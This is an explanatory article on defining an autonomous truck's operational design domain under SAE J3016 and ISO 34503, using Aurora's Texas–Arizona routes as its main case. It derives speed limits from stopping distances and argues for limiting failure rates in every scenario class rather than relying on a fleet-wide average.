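# Defining an autonomous truck's operational design domain and holding its performance steady across every scenario inside it

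## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD, or "the domain") is the set of conditions in which a developer has designed an automated driving system to drive. These conditions include the type of road, region, speed, weather, light and traffic. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver. Driverless trucks now haul freight across the southern United States, and each works only inside such a domain.

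One such trip runs from Fort Worth, Texas, to Phoenix, Arizona. Aurora Innovation, a US developer of self-driving trucks, opened the route to driverless freight in early 2026. Driverless means that no human on board drives or supervises the driving, though an observer may ride along. Many of Aurora's trucks carried an observer at the time because truck makers such as Paccar wanted one. The trip covers about 1,000 miles in about 15 hours, according to Jacobs in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route*. A person driving alone could not legally do it in one stretch, because federal rules allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window and then require 10 hours of rest.

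To reach Phoenix on its own, that truck has to handle the interstate and the ramps and surface streets at either end. For most of the year, a 15-hour run includes some darkness whatever hour it starts, so the system has to drive at night. Across 1,000 miles, the truck may meet rain, fog and desert wind on the same day, and road crews may have closed a lane. If the design leaves out any of these, the truck has to wait, or a human has to drive that part.

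Aurora added these abilities one release at a time. Its first driverless software, in April 2025, covered the road between Dallas and Houston by day. Later releases added night driving and then the road to El Paso. *米オーロラ、自動運転トラックのネットワークを3倍に拡大* (森脇, 2026), an article on the Japanese motoring site Response, reports that the fourth release added Phoenix and driving in rain, fog and high wind. In April 2025, the Phoenix trip would therefore have been outside the domain because of its route, and darkness or a storm would each have ruled it out too. This account relies on Aurora's own announcements.

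### The definition, part by part

The usual definition comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". Its open-ended list of possible conditions includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

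The words "a given driving automation system" mean that the domain belongs to a system, not to a road. Two companies' trucks can have different domains on the same interstate, and a software release can change a truck's domain. SAE International also allows each feature to have its own domain, so a car might have one for highway driving and another for parking.

The word "designed" causes the most trouble. It refers to what the developer intended, and a truck can fall short of that intention or exceed it. A truck might get through a snow shower that its developer never designed it for, but that would not put snow in the domain. It might also fail in light rain that the domain includes. Some sources blur the distinction between intention and capability. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), in summarizing the international standard ISO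 34503, treats the domain as the conditions in which the vehicle is *capable* of operating. A developer can write down a design on the first day of a project, but establishing capability takes evidence, and most of the difficulty in this subject lies in getting from one to the other.

ISO 34503 also has a separate term, the target operational domain, for the conditions in which someone wants the vehicle to work. A shipper may want a truck to run from Fort Worth to Phoenix every day of the year. If the truck's operational design domain excludes ice, it falls short of that target on icy days, when the truck stays parked.

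The phrase "presence or absence" means that a domain can require some conditions and exclude others. One of SAE International's examples is a feature for freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, which needs good lane markings and no construction. Because the definition's list is open, a developer can add any other condition that matters. For a truck, an obvious addition is the load, which the definition does not name but which changes how the vehicle brakes and behaves in a crosswind.

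J3016 also gives the example of a driverless truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them to a distribution center 30 miles away. The truck's domain consists of the port and the specific roads of the prescribed route, in daytime only.

### Road conditions, scenarios and maps

Operating conditions are whatever the truck meets on the road at a given moment, whether inside the operational design domain (ODD) or not. People often call these conditions the "ODD" too. The ODD stays the same until the developer changes it, but operating conditions can change within a minute, so the practical question on the road is always whether they are still within the ODD.

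The boundary of an operational design domain can be imprecise. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature whose domain requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by other means, such as its digital map or the vehicle ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it asks a human to take over. Under J3016, the brief gap need not count as leaving the domain, because the system determines when a change is serious enough to require a response. This is sensible, since a truck that stopped for every worn patch of paint would be a hazard. But it leaves much of the decision to the software unless the developer has specified how faded the lines can be, and for how long, before the system must respond.

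A scenario is a sequence of events on the road, such as a car cutting in ahead of the truck and braking on a wet downgrade. The domain determines whether the truck may be on a wet downgrade at all, while what the car does there is part of the scenario. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which reviews ways of generating test scenarios, describes the domain as a filter that narrows the possible scenarios to those relevant to the system's intended use. For example, a truck that never leaves the freeway doesn't need to be tested at four-way stops.

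Many scenarios remain after the filtering, and nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out. Engineers therefore group scenarios that are similar enough to test and judge together into scenario classes. All cut-ins on wet downgrades might form one class. The exposure of a class is how often it occurs, for example per million miles. Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora's trucks had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. A class with an exposure of ten per million miles would have occurred about four times over that distance.

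J3016's definition of routine operation within the ODD expressly includes responses to safety-critical events that leave little time to react. An ODD that includes wet downgrades and ordinary traffic therefore also includes a driver who cuts in on a wet downgrade and brakes for no good reason. This leaves little room to classify a dangerous scenario as outside the ODD after a near miss.

Companies announce their progress as routes, but a map covers only the geographical part of the domain. SAE International's seaport truck is inside its domain on the prescribed road at three in the afternoon but outside it on the same road at midnight. Weather also limits the domain. A truck on an approved road, heading in the right direction at a legal speed, is outside its domain in fog if the developer did not design for fog.

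森脇 reported that bad weather of all kinds constrained about 40% of Aurora's driverless operation in Texas during 2025, on roads the company had already opened to its trucks. Since the early 2026 release, fog alone no longer takes an Aurora truck out of its domain. But fog varies in density, so a domain that allows some fog still needs a limit on how thick it can be.

### Level 4, and why it changes what the domain means

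J3016 is best known for its levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (none) to 5 (no limits on where the system can drive). At Levels 1 and 2 a human is still the driver and supervises a system that helps with steering, speed or both. From Level 3 upward the system does the whole driving task while it is switched on.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether a person must be ready to take over. A Level 3 system relies on what SAE International calls a fallback-ready user, a person qualified to drive and alert enough to respond to a request to take over. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and then the person takes over. A Level 4 system must handle problems without such a person. The newest edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) briefly describes Level 4 as automated driving under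 defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk". Level 5 is not limited to defined conditions, so ISO 34503 does not require an operational design domain for it.

A truck with a limited domain and no person ready to take over, either on board or remotely, has to be Level 4. The domain matters far more for such a truck than at Level 2 or 3, where it defines where a person may use the feature. If the designers of a Level 2 or 3 feature overlooked something inside the domain, such as a mattress in the lane or a police officer waving traffic onto the wrong side of the road, a human is there to deal with it. A Level 4 system has to deal with everything it encounters inside its domain, including what its developer never thought of.

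SAE International classifies a system as Level 4 only if it can stop safely by itself in every circumstance that demands it. A system that can do this where the road has a clear shoulder, but needs a human where the shoulder is missing, is still Level 3.

The truck must also handle leaving the domain. Some exits are predictable, such as the end of the approved road or sunset, but fog can arrive with less warning. When a Level 4 truck can't continue within its domain, the system has to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not go on. The system must do the same when a part fails in a way that prevents reliable driving. Stopping in the lane, pulling off the highway and returning to a depot can all satisfy this definition, though they are very different outcomes for a loaded truck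 on an interstate at night. Getting a truck safely from highway speed to a good stopping place is a separate engineering problem.

According to a note in J3016, the system may drive temporarily outside its domain while it is responding to an exit. If a truck traveling at 65 mph runs into fog, it is already in the fog by the time the system detects it, and it still has to find the shoulder. The developer therefore has to design for some driving past the boundary, even though regular service ends there.

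A person elsewhere can still give a driverless vehicle advice or clearance when it meets a situation it cannot manage. This is called remote assistance. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and clears the vehicle to proceed. The system still does all the driving. An assistant can help a stopped truck get moving again, but cannot replace a driver when a car cuts in and the truck has two seconds to brake.

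SAE International assigns levels by the roles a design gives the human and the system, not by how well either performs them, so Level 4 is not a safety grade. The scope of the 2026 edition states that the document is not a safety standard. A company can therefore correctly describe its truck as Level 4 and publish a clearly defined domain without having shown how safely the truck drives there.

A company shows that with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The domain defines that environment, so a company that widens the domain has to extend the argument to the new part. Aurora describes its practice in roughly these terms. According to Lockridge, the company closed its safety case before it launched its second-generation trucks in July 2026, and it had used the same framework earlier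 for night driving and for the routes to El Paso, Phoenix and Laredo. Aurora set the standard itself and applied it to its own trucks.

### Where the idea came from, and why trucks began on highways

SAE International first issued J3016 in January 2014. The September 2016 revision kept the names and numbers of the levels but added supporting terms and many more examples (SAE International, 2016). The trade magazine *Heavy Duty Trucking* credited J3016's spread partly to the US Department of Transportation, whose use of the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy made J3016, in the magazine's view, the de facto global standard. In 2017, voluntary federal guidance encouraged developers to define and document an operational design domain for every automated driving system they tested or deployed on public roads. SAE developed the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization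 for Standardization, which published a technically equivalent text.

A developer can make a domain as small as it likes, which helps explain where driverless trucks first appeared. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the job as attractive because it looks well defined, with the truck mostly driving down a highway along a known route. An access-controlled highway has no crossroads or driveways and few pedestrians, which removes whole classes of scenario before testing begins. A route between two fixed terminals lets the developer map and drive the same road repeatedly. Long highway runs also make commercial sense because they are where limits on a human driver's hours cause the most delay.

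Paxton adds that self-driving trucks seemed close to succeeding for years but made little progress, and that many of the companies failed in the early 2020s. Keeping a truck on a highway route narrows the domain a great deal, but it doesn't limit the weather. Highway speeds are also high, and a loaded truck at 65 mph needs far more road to stop than a delivery van in town. Its sensors therefore have to detect a stalled car or a lost tire much farther ahead, including at night and in the rain if the domain includes them.

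## Writing the domain down as limits that can be checked

A dispatcher deciding whether a truck should leave the terminal in the rain needs a limit with a number, a unit and a method of measurement, such as 5 millimeters of rain an hour averaged over ten minutes. A domain described only as "highway driving in rain" does not give the dispatcher enough information to decide. J3016 leaves the choice of numbers to the developer.

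### From a route to a set of limits

Defining the domain starts with a job, which sets the route, the kind of freight and the timetable. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), published shortly before the company's first driverless trips, outlines how Aurora gets from the job to a domain. The company lists the roads, conditions, uses and restrictions in the area where it wants to operate, along with the scenarios it expects there, and begins simulating those scenarios. Trained operators then drive the roads manually to collect data. Engineers review the recordings, develop the abilities the route requires, and keep revising the software as testing continues.

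Manual driving shows what the list is missing. A map gives the number of lanes and the posted speed, but a driver finds the bridge with no shoulder, the exit where the lane markings have worn away and the low stretch where water collects after a storm. The domain has to include or exclude each of these.

Engineers also analyze the hazards. The standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by a part failing, and ISO 21448 covers those that arise even when every part works. A low sun that washes out a camera image is a triggering condition, meaning a circumstance that exposes a limitation of the system and leads to hazardous behavior although nothing is broken.

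Aurora sorts scenarios by whether its engineers know about them and whether the truck handles them safely. When a known scenario is unsafe, the company can change the system or restrict its use. Aurora gives the example of icy roads. It had not designed its system for them, so it kept its trucks off them. Many limits in a domain begin as hazards that the engineers have decided to avoid for now.

Scenarios that nobody has thought of are harder. Aurora gives the example of a truck carrying wind turbine blades. If a developer had never considered oversized loads, its list would omit them, and its system might track such a vehicle badly. Aurora reports that its own trucks have encountered these loads and can respond to them. Any list that experts write in advance will have some such gaps, so developers have to update it with what they learn on the road.

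The developer then sets a value for each limit and revises it as evidence comes in. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft of ISO 34503 that national standards bodies voted on, describes this as a repeated process in which limits can widen or narrow. It also recommends comparing the finished domain, before service begins, with what users and authorities require where the vehicles will operate. For a freight company, that comparison can show how many days a year a given wind limit would keep its trucks parked.

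### A common list of conditions

ISO 34503, published in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives developers a checklist. It grew out of a British specification, PAS 1883. Khastgir wrote that specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), with a steering group that included the UK's weather service. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

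The checklist, or taxonomy, sorts conditions into three groups:

- **Scenery** covers everything with a fixed location, including roads, lanes, surfaces, junctions, tunnels and road works. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens and closes, because it stays in the same place.
- **Environmental conditions** cover weather, temperature, particles in the air, light, and the radio and satellite signals that some systems rely on.
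- **Dynamic elements** cover the traffic and the automated vehicle itself.

The draft ISO standard requires the developer to provide an objective measurement for every attribute. This is easy for lane width and harder for weather, where Khastgir gives the most detailed guidance. Wind needs both an average over a stated period, preferably 2 to 10 minutes, and a gust value, which is the highest average over any 3 seconds. Common wind scales are based on measurements taken 10 meters above open, flat ground, which is far higher than the roof of a trailer.

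The developer must state the rain limit as a rate in millimeters per hour. Khastgir suggests bands of less than 2.5 mm/h for light rain, up to 7.6 mm/h for moderate rain and up to 50 mm/h for heavy rain. The developer must also state the period and area over which the rate is averaged, since rain can change within seconds and within tens of meters. A truck can therefore encounter rain much heavier than the nearest weather station measures.

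Fog is measured by its meteorological optical range, the distance over which the air weakens a beam of light to 5% of its strength. This range describes visible light, so it suits a camera better than a radar or a lidar (which measures distance with a laser), and two trucks with different sensors could need different fog limits.

Even day and night need numerical limits. Khastgir treats illumination above 2,000 lux as day and below 1 lux as night. Dusk, dawn and many streetlit roads fall in between, so a domain that lists only "day and night" in this sense leaves them out.

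A broad word can also include too much. If a developer writes only "rain", the domain includes every kind of rain in the taxonomy, even a cloudburst of more than 100 mm/h. The draft ISO standard therefore requires a developer whose system can handle only light rain to write the 2.5 mm/h limit into the domain.

### What a truck adds

The only attribute PAS 1883 requires for the automated vehicle itself is its speed. It suggests a few others, such as predefined routes, and lets developers extend the list. A tractor-trailer needs several additions to the list, because the same tractor can pull a full refrigerated trailer in the morning and an empty one at night.

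The type of trailer affects how the truck turns, what its sensors can detect behind it and how the load moves. Liquid in a half-full tanker, for instance, surges when the truck brakes. Aurora reported hauling dry vans, refrigerated trailers and intermodal trailers, which carry shipping containers. A domain limited to those types would exclude a tanker even on an approved road in good weather.

On a level road, load has a modest effect on stopping distance. Lascurain (2015), in *Effects of Tire Rolling Resistance On Class 8 Tractor-Trailer Stopping Distance*, measured repeated stops from 60 mph with one truck, four sets of tires and two weights. Raising the weight from 60,000 to 80,000 pounds lengthened the average dry stop of roughly 225 feet by between half a foot and 14 feet, depending on the tires. A heavier truck presses its tires harder against the road, which gives them more grip as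 long as the brakes are strong enough to use it. Temperature made the comparison less precise, since stops tended to be longer on warmer days and the heavy and light runs did not always take place at the same temperature.

Weight matters more on a long downgrade. The brakes have to absorb the energy of the descent, and a truck that weighs a third more produces a third more heat at the same speed. Brakes lose force when they are hot, so a truck's domain needs a limit on grade that accounts for both the load and the length of the slope.

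Crosswind, by contrast, is a bigger problem for an empty trailer, which presents the same side to the wind as a full one but has much less weight to hold it down. A 30 mph headwind mostly increases fuel use, while the same wind from the side can push the truck out of its lane. The truck's own speed adds to the airflow over the trailer, so slowing down reduces the side force. A single wind limit therefore has to be low enough for an empty trailer at full speed with the wind from the worst direction.

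### Deriving a speed limit from stopping distance

A developer can derive a speed limit from basic physics. The truck must be able to stop within the distance at which it reliably detects an obstacle. Its stopping distance is the ground it covers before the brakes act plus the ground it covers while braking:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed in meters per second, *t* is the delay in seconds, and *a* is the rate at which the truck slows, in m/s². The second part of the formula follows because a truck losing *a* meters per second every second takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is half of *v*.

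At 65 mph (29.1 meters per second) with an assumed delay of half a second, the formula gives these distances:

| Road | Assumed braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry and level | 4 m/s² | 120 m |
| Wet and level | 2.5 m/s² | 183 m |
| Wet, falling 5% | 2.0 m/s² after the pull of gravity | 225 m |

On the slope, gravity pulls the truck forward with about 5% of its full strength, or 0.5 m/s², which cancels a fifth of the braking. Speed has an even larger effect because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 75 mph, stopping on a wet, level road takes about 242 meters.

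The same formula gives a speed limit for fog. Suppose fog cuts reliable detection to 120 meters on the wet, level road. Setting the distance to 120 and solving for *v* gives 23.3 meters per second, or about 52 mph. A truck that enters such fog at 65 mph has to slow to that speed, or its domain has to exclude fog that thick.

These results depend on the assumed braking, which can be checked against measured stops. At 80,000 pounds, Lascurain's test truck stopped from 60 mph in an average of 224 to 227 feet on dry concrete, depending on the tires, and 256 to 273 feet on wet concrete. Those distances imply average braking of about 5.2 m/s² on dry concrete and 4.3 to 4.6 m/s² on wet concrete, both well above the assumed values.

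Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 121 sets minimum braking performance for new trucks. Most loaded tractors must be able to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet, and a small number of very heavy ones within 310 feet, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems* (2013). NHTSA, which regulates US vehicle safety, used a formula that allows 0.45 seconds for air pressure to build up in the brakes. By that formula, stopping within 250 feet requires steady braking of about 5.1 m/s², and stopping within 310 feet requires about 4.1 m/s². But the standard tests the tractor with a trailer that has no brakes, and only one of six stops has to meet the limit.

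Trucks on the road will often do worse than either set of numbers. Lascurain's tests used brakes worn in by the official procedure and a concrete pad with very good grip, yet the results varied from day to day, and some wet tests gave clearly different averages when repeated. NHTSA picked one tractor for further research because it had earlier stopped in 249 feet, but it needed about 295 feet when the agency prepared it for the new tests. That is an average deceleration of 4.0 m/s², the value assumed above for a dry road, which makes it a sensible allowance for a truck whose brakes are no longer at their best.

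The wet value of 2.5 m/s² leaves a much larger margin but limits the truck to 52 mph in the fog. With the lowest wet braking that Lascurain measured, 4.3 m/s², a truck that can detect obstacles at 120 meters could travel at about 67 mph and would not have to slow down for the fog. The choice between 52 mph and no reduction depends on how much worse the developer expects the road, tires and brakes to be than those in the test-pad measurements. A developer could narrow that range by measuring the braking of its own fleet on the worst pavement along the route.

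The half-second delay also needs checking. If braking builds up evenly over 0.45 seconds, the build-up adds as much stopping distance as about 0.22 seconds of travel at full speed. That leaves less than 0.3 seconds of the half-second for the system to recognize the obstacle and decide to brake. Every extra tenth of a second adds about 3 meters at 65 mph.

Aurora claims that its long-range lidar can detect and track objects more than 450 meters away. That is twice the 225 meters needed to stop on the wet downgrade, and a truck at 65 mph takes about 15 seconds to travel 450 meters. Aurora also says this lidar detects objects nearly nine seconds earlier than conventional lidar at highway speeds. If that means 65 mph, the truck travels about 260 meters in nine seconds, so conventional lidar would have a range of roughly 190 meters. That is barely enough for the wet stop on level ground and too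 short for the one on the downgrade, so the longer range is useful for a loaded truck.

Still, a developer cannot put 450 meters straight into the formula, because Aurora does not say in the report what object, weather or success rate the figure assumes. A black tire on the road returns far less laser light than the back of a trailer, and fog and heavy rain shorten the range. The speed limit has to be based on the distance at which the truck almost always spots the hardest-to-detect object it must stop for.

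### Why limits must cover combinations

Suppose a developer writes down two limits, a top speed of 65 mph and a minimum detection range of 120 meters. These limits are reasonable on a dry, level road, where a truck at 65 mph can stop in 120 meters. On a wet road, the truck can obey both limits and still be unable to stop in time. By the formula, it would hit a stationary obstacle at about 40 mph.

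The developer could fix this with stricter separate limits. It could cap the speed at 52 mph all year, but that would stretch a 1,000-mile trip from about 15 hours to more than 19. It could instead exclude wet roads whenever detection falls below 183 meters, but that would leave the truck parked in conditions it could handle at a lower speed. A combined rule avoids both problems by lowering the permitted speed as the detection range shrinks. The rule can also account for slope. With detection at 120 meters on the wet 5% downgrade, the limit is about 47 mph.

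The standards allow for rules like this. The draft ISO standard gives the example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h in dry conditions but only 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir warns that a checklist can miss such dependencies. In one of his examples, a table lists motorways as permitted, but the rule against using them in rain appears only in the written version of the same domain. He also advises developers to consider combinations of weather conditions, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze.

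Experts can write the stopping-distance rule because the physics is simple. Other relations are harder to foresee, such as how low sun, spray and a dirty lens together affect a camera. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) argues that domains written by experts are often incomplete for this reason, and proposes building the domain from recorded conditions instead.

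In their method, each recorded set of conditions *i* receives a function α*ᵢ* that equals 1 at the recorded point and falls toward 0 for conditions that differ more and more from it. The overall score of a new set of conditions *x* combines all of these functions:

α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α*ₙ*(*x*))

The new conditions belong to the domain if the score reaches a set threshold. If a recorded example from outside the domain also reaches the threshold, the method narrows the functions responsible until the example's score falls below it. The resulting region can have any shape, so it can follow a curved boundary such as the one relating safe speed to detection range.

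Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and on an aviation problem, not on trucks. Someone must also decide which recorded conditions belong inside the domain. A thousand recordings of uneventful trips in rain do not show that a truck could have stopped for a stalled car in the same conditions. For a truck developer, the method looks more useful for finding relations that the experts missed than for replacing the limits they derived.

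### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A restrictive definition allows only the conditions it lists, while a permissive definition allows everything except the conditions it lists. In an early concept paper, ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and toolmakers that writes data standards, notes that a blank permissive definition lets the vehicle drive in every condition in the taxonomy and a blank restrictive one lets it drive in none. ASAM adds that a permissive definition with no entry for lane width would commit an ordinary vehicle to lanes just 1.5 meters wide.

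Permissive and restrictive domains differ mainly in how they treat a condition the writer forgot to include. If nobody mentions blowing dust, a permissive domain lets the truck drive in it, while a restrictive domain keeps the truck parked. The restrictive mistake costs money, but it will soon be noticed because a dispatcher will ask why the truck isn't moving. The permissive mistake can stay hidden until the truck meets a dust storm. Restrictive is the better default for a truck with no driver to notice the problem.

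A restrictive domain excludes dust by default only if dust appears in the taxonomy. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can be exhaustive and asks only that a definition determine what is permitted for every attribute in the taxonomy it uses. Restrictive lists also work poorly for objects on the road, because no one can list every object that might fall off a trailer, and a truck that was safe only around listed objects would not be safe on an interstate. ASAM proposed a mixture of explicit inclusions, explicit exclusions and exceptions. For a truck, one reasonable mixture is to list the permitted roads, weather and loads, and to require the system to cope with any object it meets within those limits.

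### Putting the limits into a form that software can read

A domain with hundreds of attributes and many conditional rules is hard to check by eye. If the domain is in a format that software can read, a program can sort test scenarios into those inside and outside it, find rules that contradict each other, and list what changed between two releases. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a standard for writing domains in such a format, on April 3, 2025. A developer can write the domain in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), a spreadsheet, or ASAM's language for test scenarios, and can translate it between these forms.

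The earlier concept paper compares a domain to a database query that answers yes or no for every possible situation. Whoever writes the domain therefore has to decide exactly how faded a lane line can be before the answer becomes no. Every quantity that has a unit must be stated with it. One sample statement defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h in drops larger than 1 mm, whereas heavy rain in PAS 1883 starts at 7.6 mm/h. Two companies could both approve "moderate rain" and mean different weather, but a program comparing their numerical limits would catch the difference.

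*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO 34503 taxonomy into a template written in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuring software and products. The template gives each attribute a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default value. A developer fills it in, and the program rejects any value outside the range. When the researchers entered a speed of 31 against a limit of 30, the program stopped and pointed to the line with the violated rule. The template is restrictive, and the developer must fill in some attributes, such as whether traffic drives on the left or the right, because they have no default.

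Skoglund and colleagues describe their work as an initial proof of concept that may contain errors. Pkl does not track versions by itself, and their template does not refer directly to the ISO text, so someone has to check by hand that each entry still matches the standard's meaning. The speed in their printed example has no unit. Default values save work, but they can also fill in an attribute that nobody on the project has thought about.

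With either format, a program can check only whether what people have written is consistent. It can reject a value of 31 against a limit of 30, but it can't determine whether 30 is safe. That limit still has to come from something like the stopping-distance calculation, together with tests.

### Aurora's published domain

Few outsiders ever see a developer's full domain, which may run to many pages of rules. Aurora published a summary in its 2025 report:

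| Condition | What Aurora listed for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Area | Public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona |
| Named routes | Dallas–Houston, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix |
| Posted speed limits | 25 to 75 mph |
| Truck speed | Cruises at 65 mph, up to 75 mph to merge or overtake |
| Wind | Sustained to 25 mph, gusts to 35 mph |
| Road works | Highway work zones with cones and barriers |
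| Light | Day and night |
| Rain | Light to medium |
| Ice | Excluded |

The speed and wind limits are the most useful entries, because anyone can compare them with a road sign or a weather report. A sustained 25 mph wind is about 11 meters per second, which is a strong breeze on the scale in PAS 1883, and a 35 mph gust reaches the speed of a near gale. But Aurora gives no averaging period, height or direction for the wind, and it does not say whether the limits change when the trailer is empty. It also gives no rate for "light to medium rain" and does not define "medium". If that means the moderate band in PAS 1883, the limit is 7.6 mm/h.

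The summary also combines the conditions that Aurora expected at launch with those it expected over the rest of 2025, and it includes trips with a human operator on board. It therefore does not show what the trucks could do without a driver when Aurora published it. It lists night and light to medium rain, although Aurora validated driverless trips in those conditions only with later releases. Elsewhere, the same report describes driverless operation in bad weather as a plan for later that year. A shipper who read only the list could have expected driverless trucks to run at night and in rain from the first day of service.

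A published domain can therefore be wider than the one in force. Readers could tell the two apart if each entry included a date, a software release and a note on whether a human had to be on board. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) provides a shared vocabulary for such descriptions and addresses communication with public agencies and the public.

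Other developers have chosen different domains. Kodiak, another US company, began driverless work in late 2024 by hauling sand for oil and gas wells on private roads in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. These roads have little public traffic, and speeds are lower than on an interstate. At 25 mph, a truck that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² stops in about 31 meters, so it needs a much shorter detection range than a truck on the interstate to Houston. But Kodiak's trucks had to deal with dust, rough surfaces and roads without painted lanes. Neither domain contains the other, and a count of approved miles would not show which is harder.

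### Common drafting errors

The simplest error is to use a word such as "normal", because normal weather in Houston includes downpours that would be unusual in El Paso. An author who means at most 7.6 mm of rain an hour and winds below 25 mph should write those limits.

Some limits look more precise but still cannot be measured. Aurora's summary includes "weather conditions for which we understand how the Aurora Driver will perform" (the Aurora Driver is its automated driving system). This makes sense as a principle for engineers, but nobody outside the company can use it to decide whether a given storm is inside the domain, and the answer can change whenever the company's understanding does.

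Limits can also get lost between documents. Khastgir reproduces the domain of a trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London in two forms. The checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", while the written version permits both without mentioning depth. A vehicle in deep snow would therefore be outside the domain under the checklist but inside it under the written version, and neither defines "small". Keeping a single master version and generating the others from it would prevent the mismatch.

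Writers also leave out attributes that don't matter for the vehicle they have in mind. A sample domain in PAS 1883 permits upward and downward slopes without giving a gradient. That might be enough for a light shuttle in a flat city, but an 80,000-pound truck on a 5% downgrade needs a numerical gradient limit.

It is also a mistake to exclude something the truck can't avoid. The law generally keeps pedestrians off interstates, but a driver whose car has broken down may still step into the lane. If the domain excludes pedestrians, the truck will then be outside it without warning. Fog can be excluded because the operator can check the forecast and the truck can slow down as the fog thickens. PAS 1883 includes pedestrians and animals in the traffic that developers have to consider when defining a domain.

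Finally, limits often omit how long a condition has to last. If the limit is 7.6 mm of rain an hour at any instant, a ten-second burst would force the truck to look for a place to stop, and stopping on a highway shoulder has its own risks. If the limit is an hourly average, the truck could drive through five minutes of rain at 60 mm/h, which PAS 1883 classes as violent, without exceeding the limit, because only 5 mm would have fallen. The draft ISO standard permits limits with a duration, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. Such a limit is safe only if the truck can handle heavy rain for that long, so the developer has to test the truck in those conditions.

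## Why performance must hold in every scenario and not only on average

A truck can stay within every limit of its domain and still drive far less safely in some parts of it than in others. A single figure for failures per million miles does not show this, because it combines miles of every kind.

### How the average depends on the mix of miles

Suppose engineers sort all of a truck's miles into scenario classes. To get the average failure rate, they multiply the exposure of each class by the failure rate in that class and add up the results:

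average = *e*₁ × *f*₁ + *e*₂ × *f*₂ + … + *eₙ* × *fₙ*

Here *eᵢ* is the share of miles in class *i*, and *fᵢ* is the number of failures per mile in that class. The truck fails when it misses the pass criterion for a class, which is the measurable result it must achieve to count as safe there, such as stopping short of a stalled car.

In an invented domain with only two classes of miles, routine miles make up 999 of every 1,000, and the truck fails once in 10 million of them. Hard miles, perhaps in heavy rain after dark, make up the other 1 in 1,000, and the truck fails once in 10,000 of them. Over a billion miles, the truck fails about 100 times in each class. The average is about one failure in 5 million miles, yet the truck is 1,000 times as likely to fail on a hard mile as on a routine one.

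If a new route or a wet season makes hard miles ten times as common, or 1 in 100, the truck has about 99 failures on routine miles and 1,000 on hard ones over a billion miles. The average failure rate rises about 5.5-fold, to one failure in roughly 910,000 miles, although the truck hasn't changed. Conversely, a company that adds easy daytime miles until hard miles are only 1 in 10,000 cuts its average failure rate nearly in half without making any mile safer.

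The average is also a poor guide to what engineers should fix. Making the original truck ten times safer on either routine miles or hard miles cuts failures from 200 to 110 per billion miles. But once hard miles are 1 in 100, the truck with better routine driving has about 1,010 failures per billion miles, while the truck with better hard driving has about 199.

Limiting the failure rate in each class removes this dependence on the mix. Because the shares add up to 1, the average cannot exceed the failure rate of the worst class. If the truck fails at most once in 2 million miles in every class, its average is at least that good on any route and in any season, provided the classes cover everything the truck meets.

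### Why weak spots matter more without a driver

A human supervisor can compensate for a system's weaknesses. If a test driver takes over in every downpour, the truck records no failures in heavy rain, whether or not it could have coped alone. Without that driver, everyone nearby is exposed to the truck's own failure rate in a downpour. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Widen, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that removing the human driver greatly widens what safety has to cover, especially on open roads, where a vehicle may encounter anything.

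Exposure can also change quickly with the seasons, new routes or a software release. When Aurora added rain, fog and high wind to its driverless domain in early 2026, its trucks could start driving in weather that had previously kept them parked. An average from the year before would have been of little use for predicting how they would perform in that weather.

Difficult conditions also tend to affect many trucks at once. One storm over Interstate 10 can put every truck on the route into the same difficult class of scenario within an hour, and all of them run the same software. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) warn that a faulty update or a large power cut could cause many severe crashes at once. Human drivers are unlikely to fail together, since one may brake too late while another has already pulled off the road. A forecast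 that treats failures as independent could therefore be badly wrong for a fleet.

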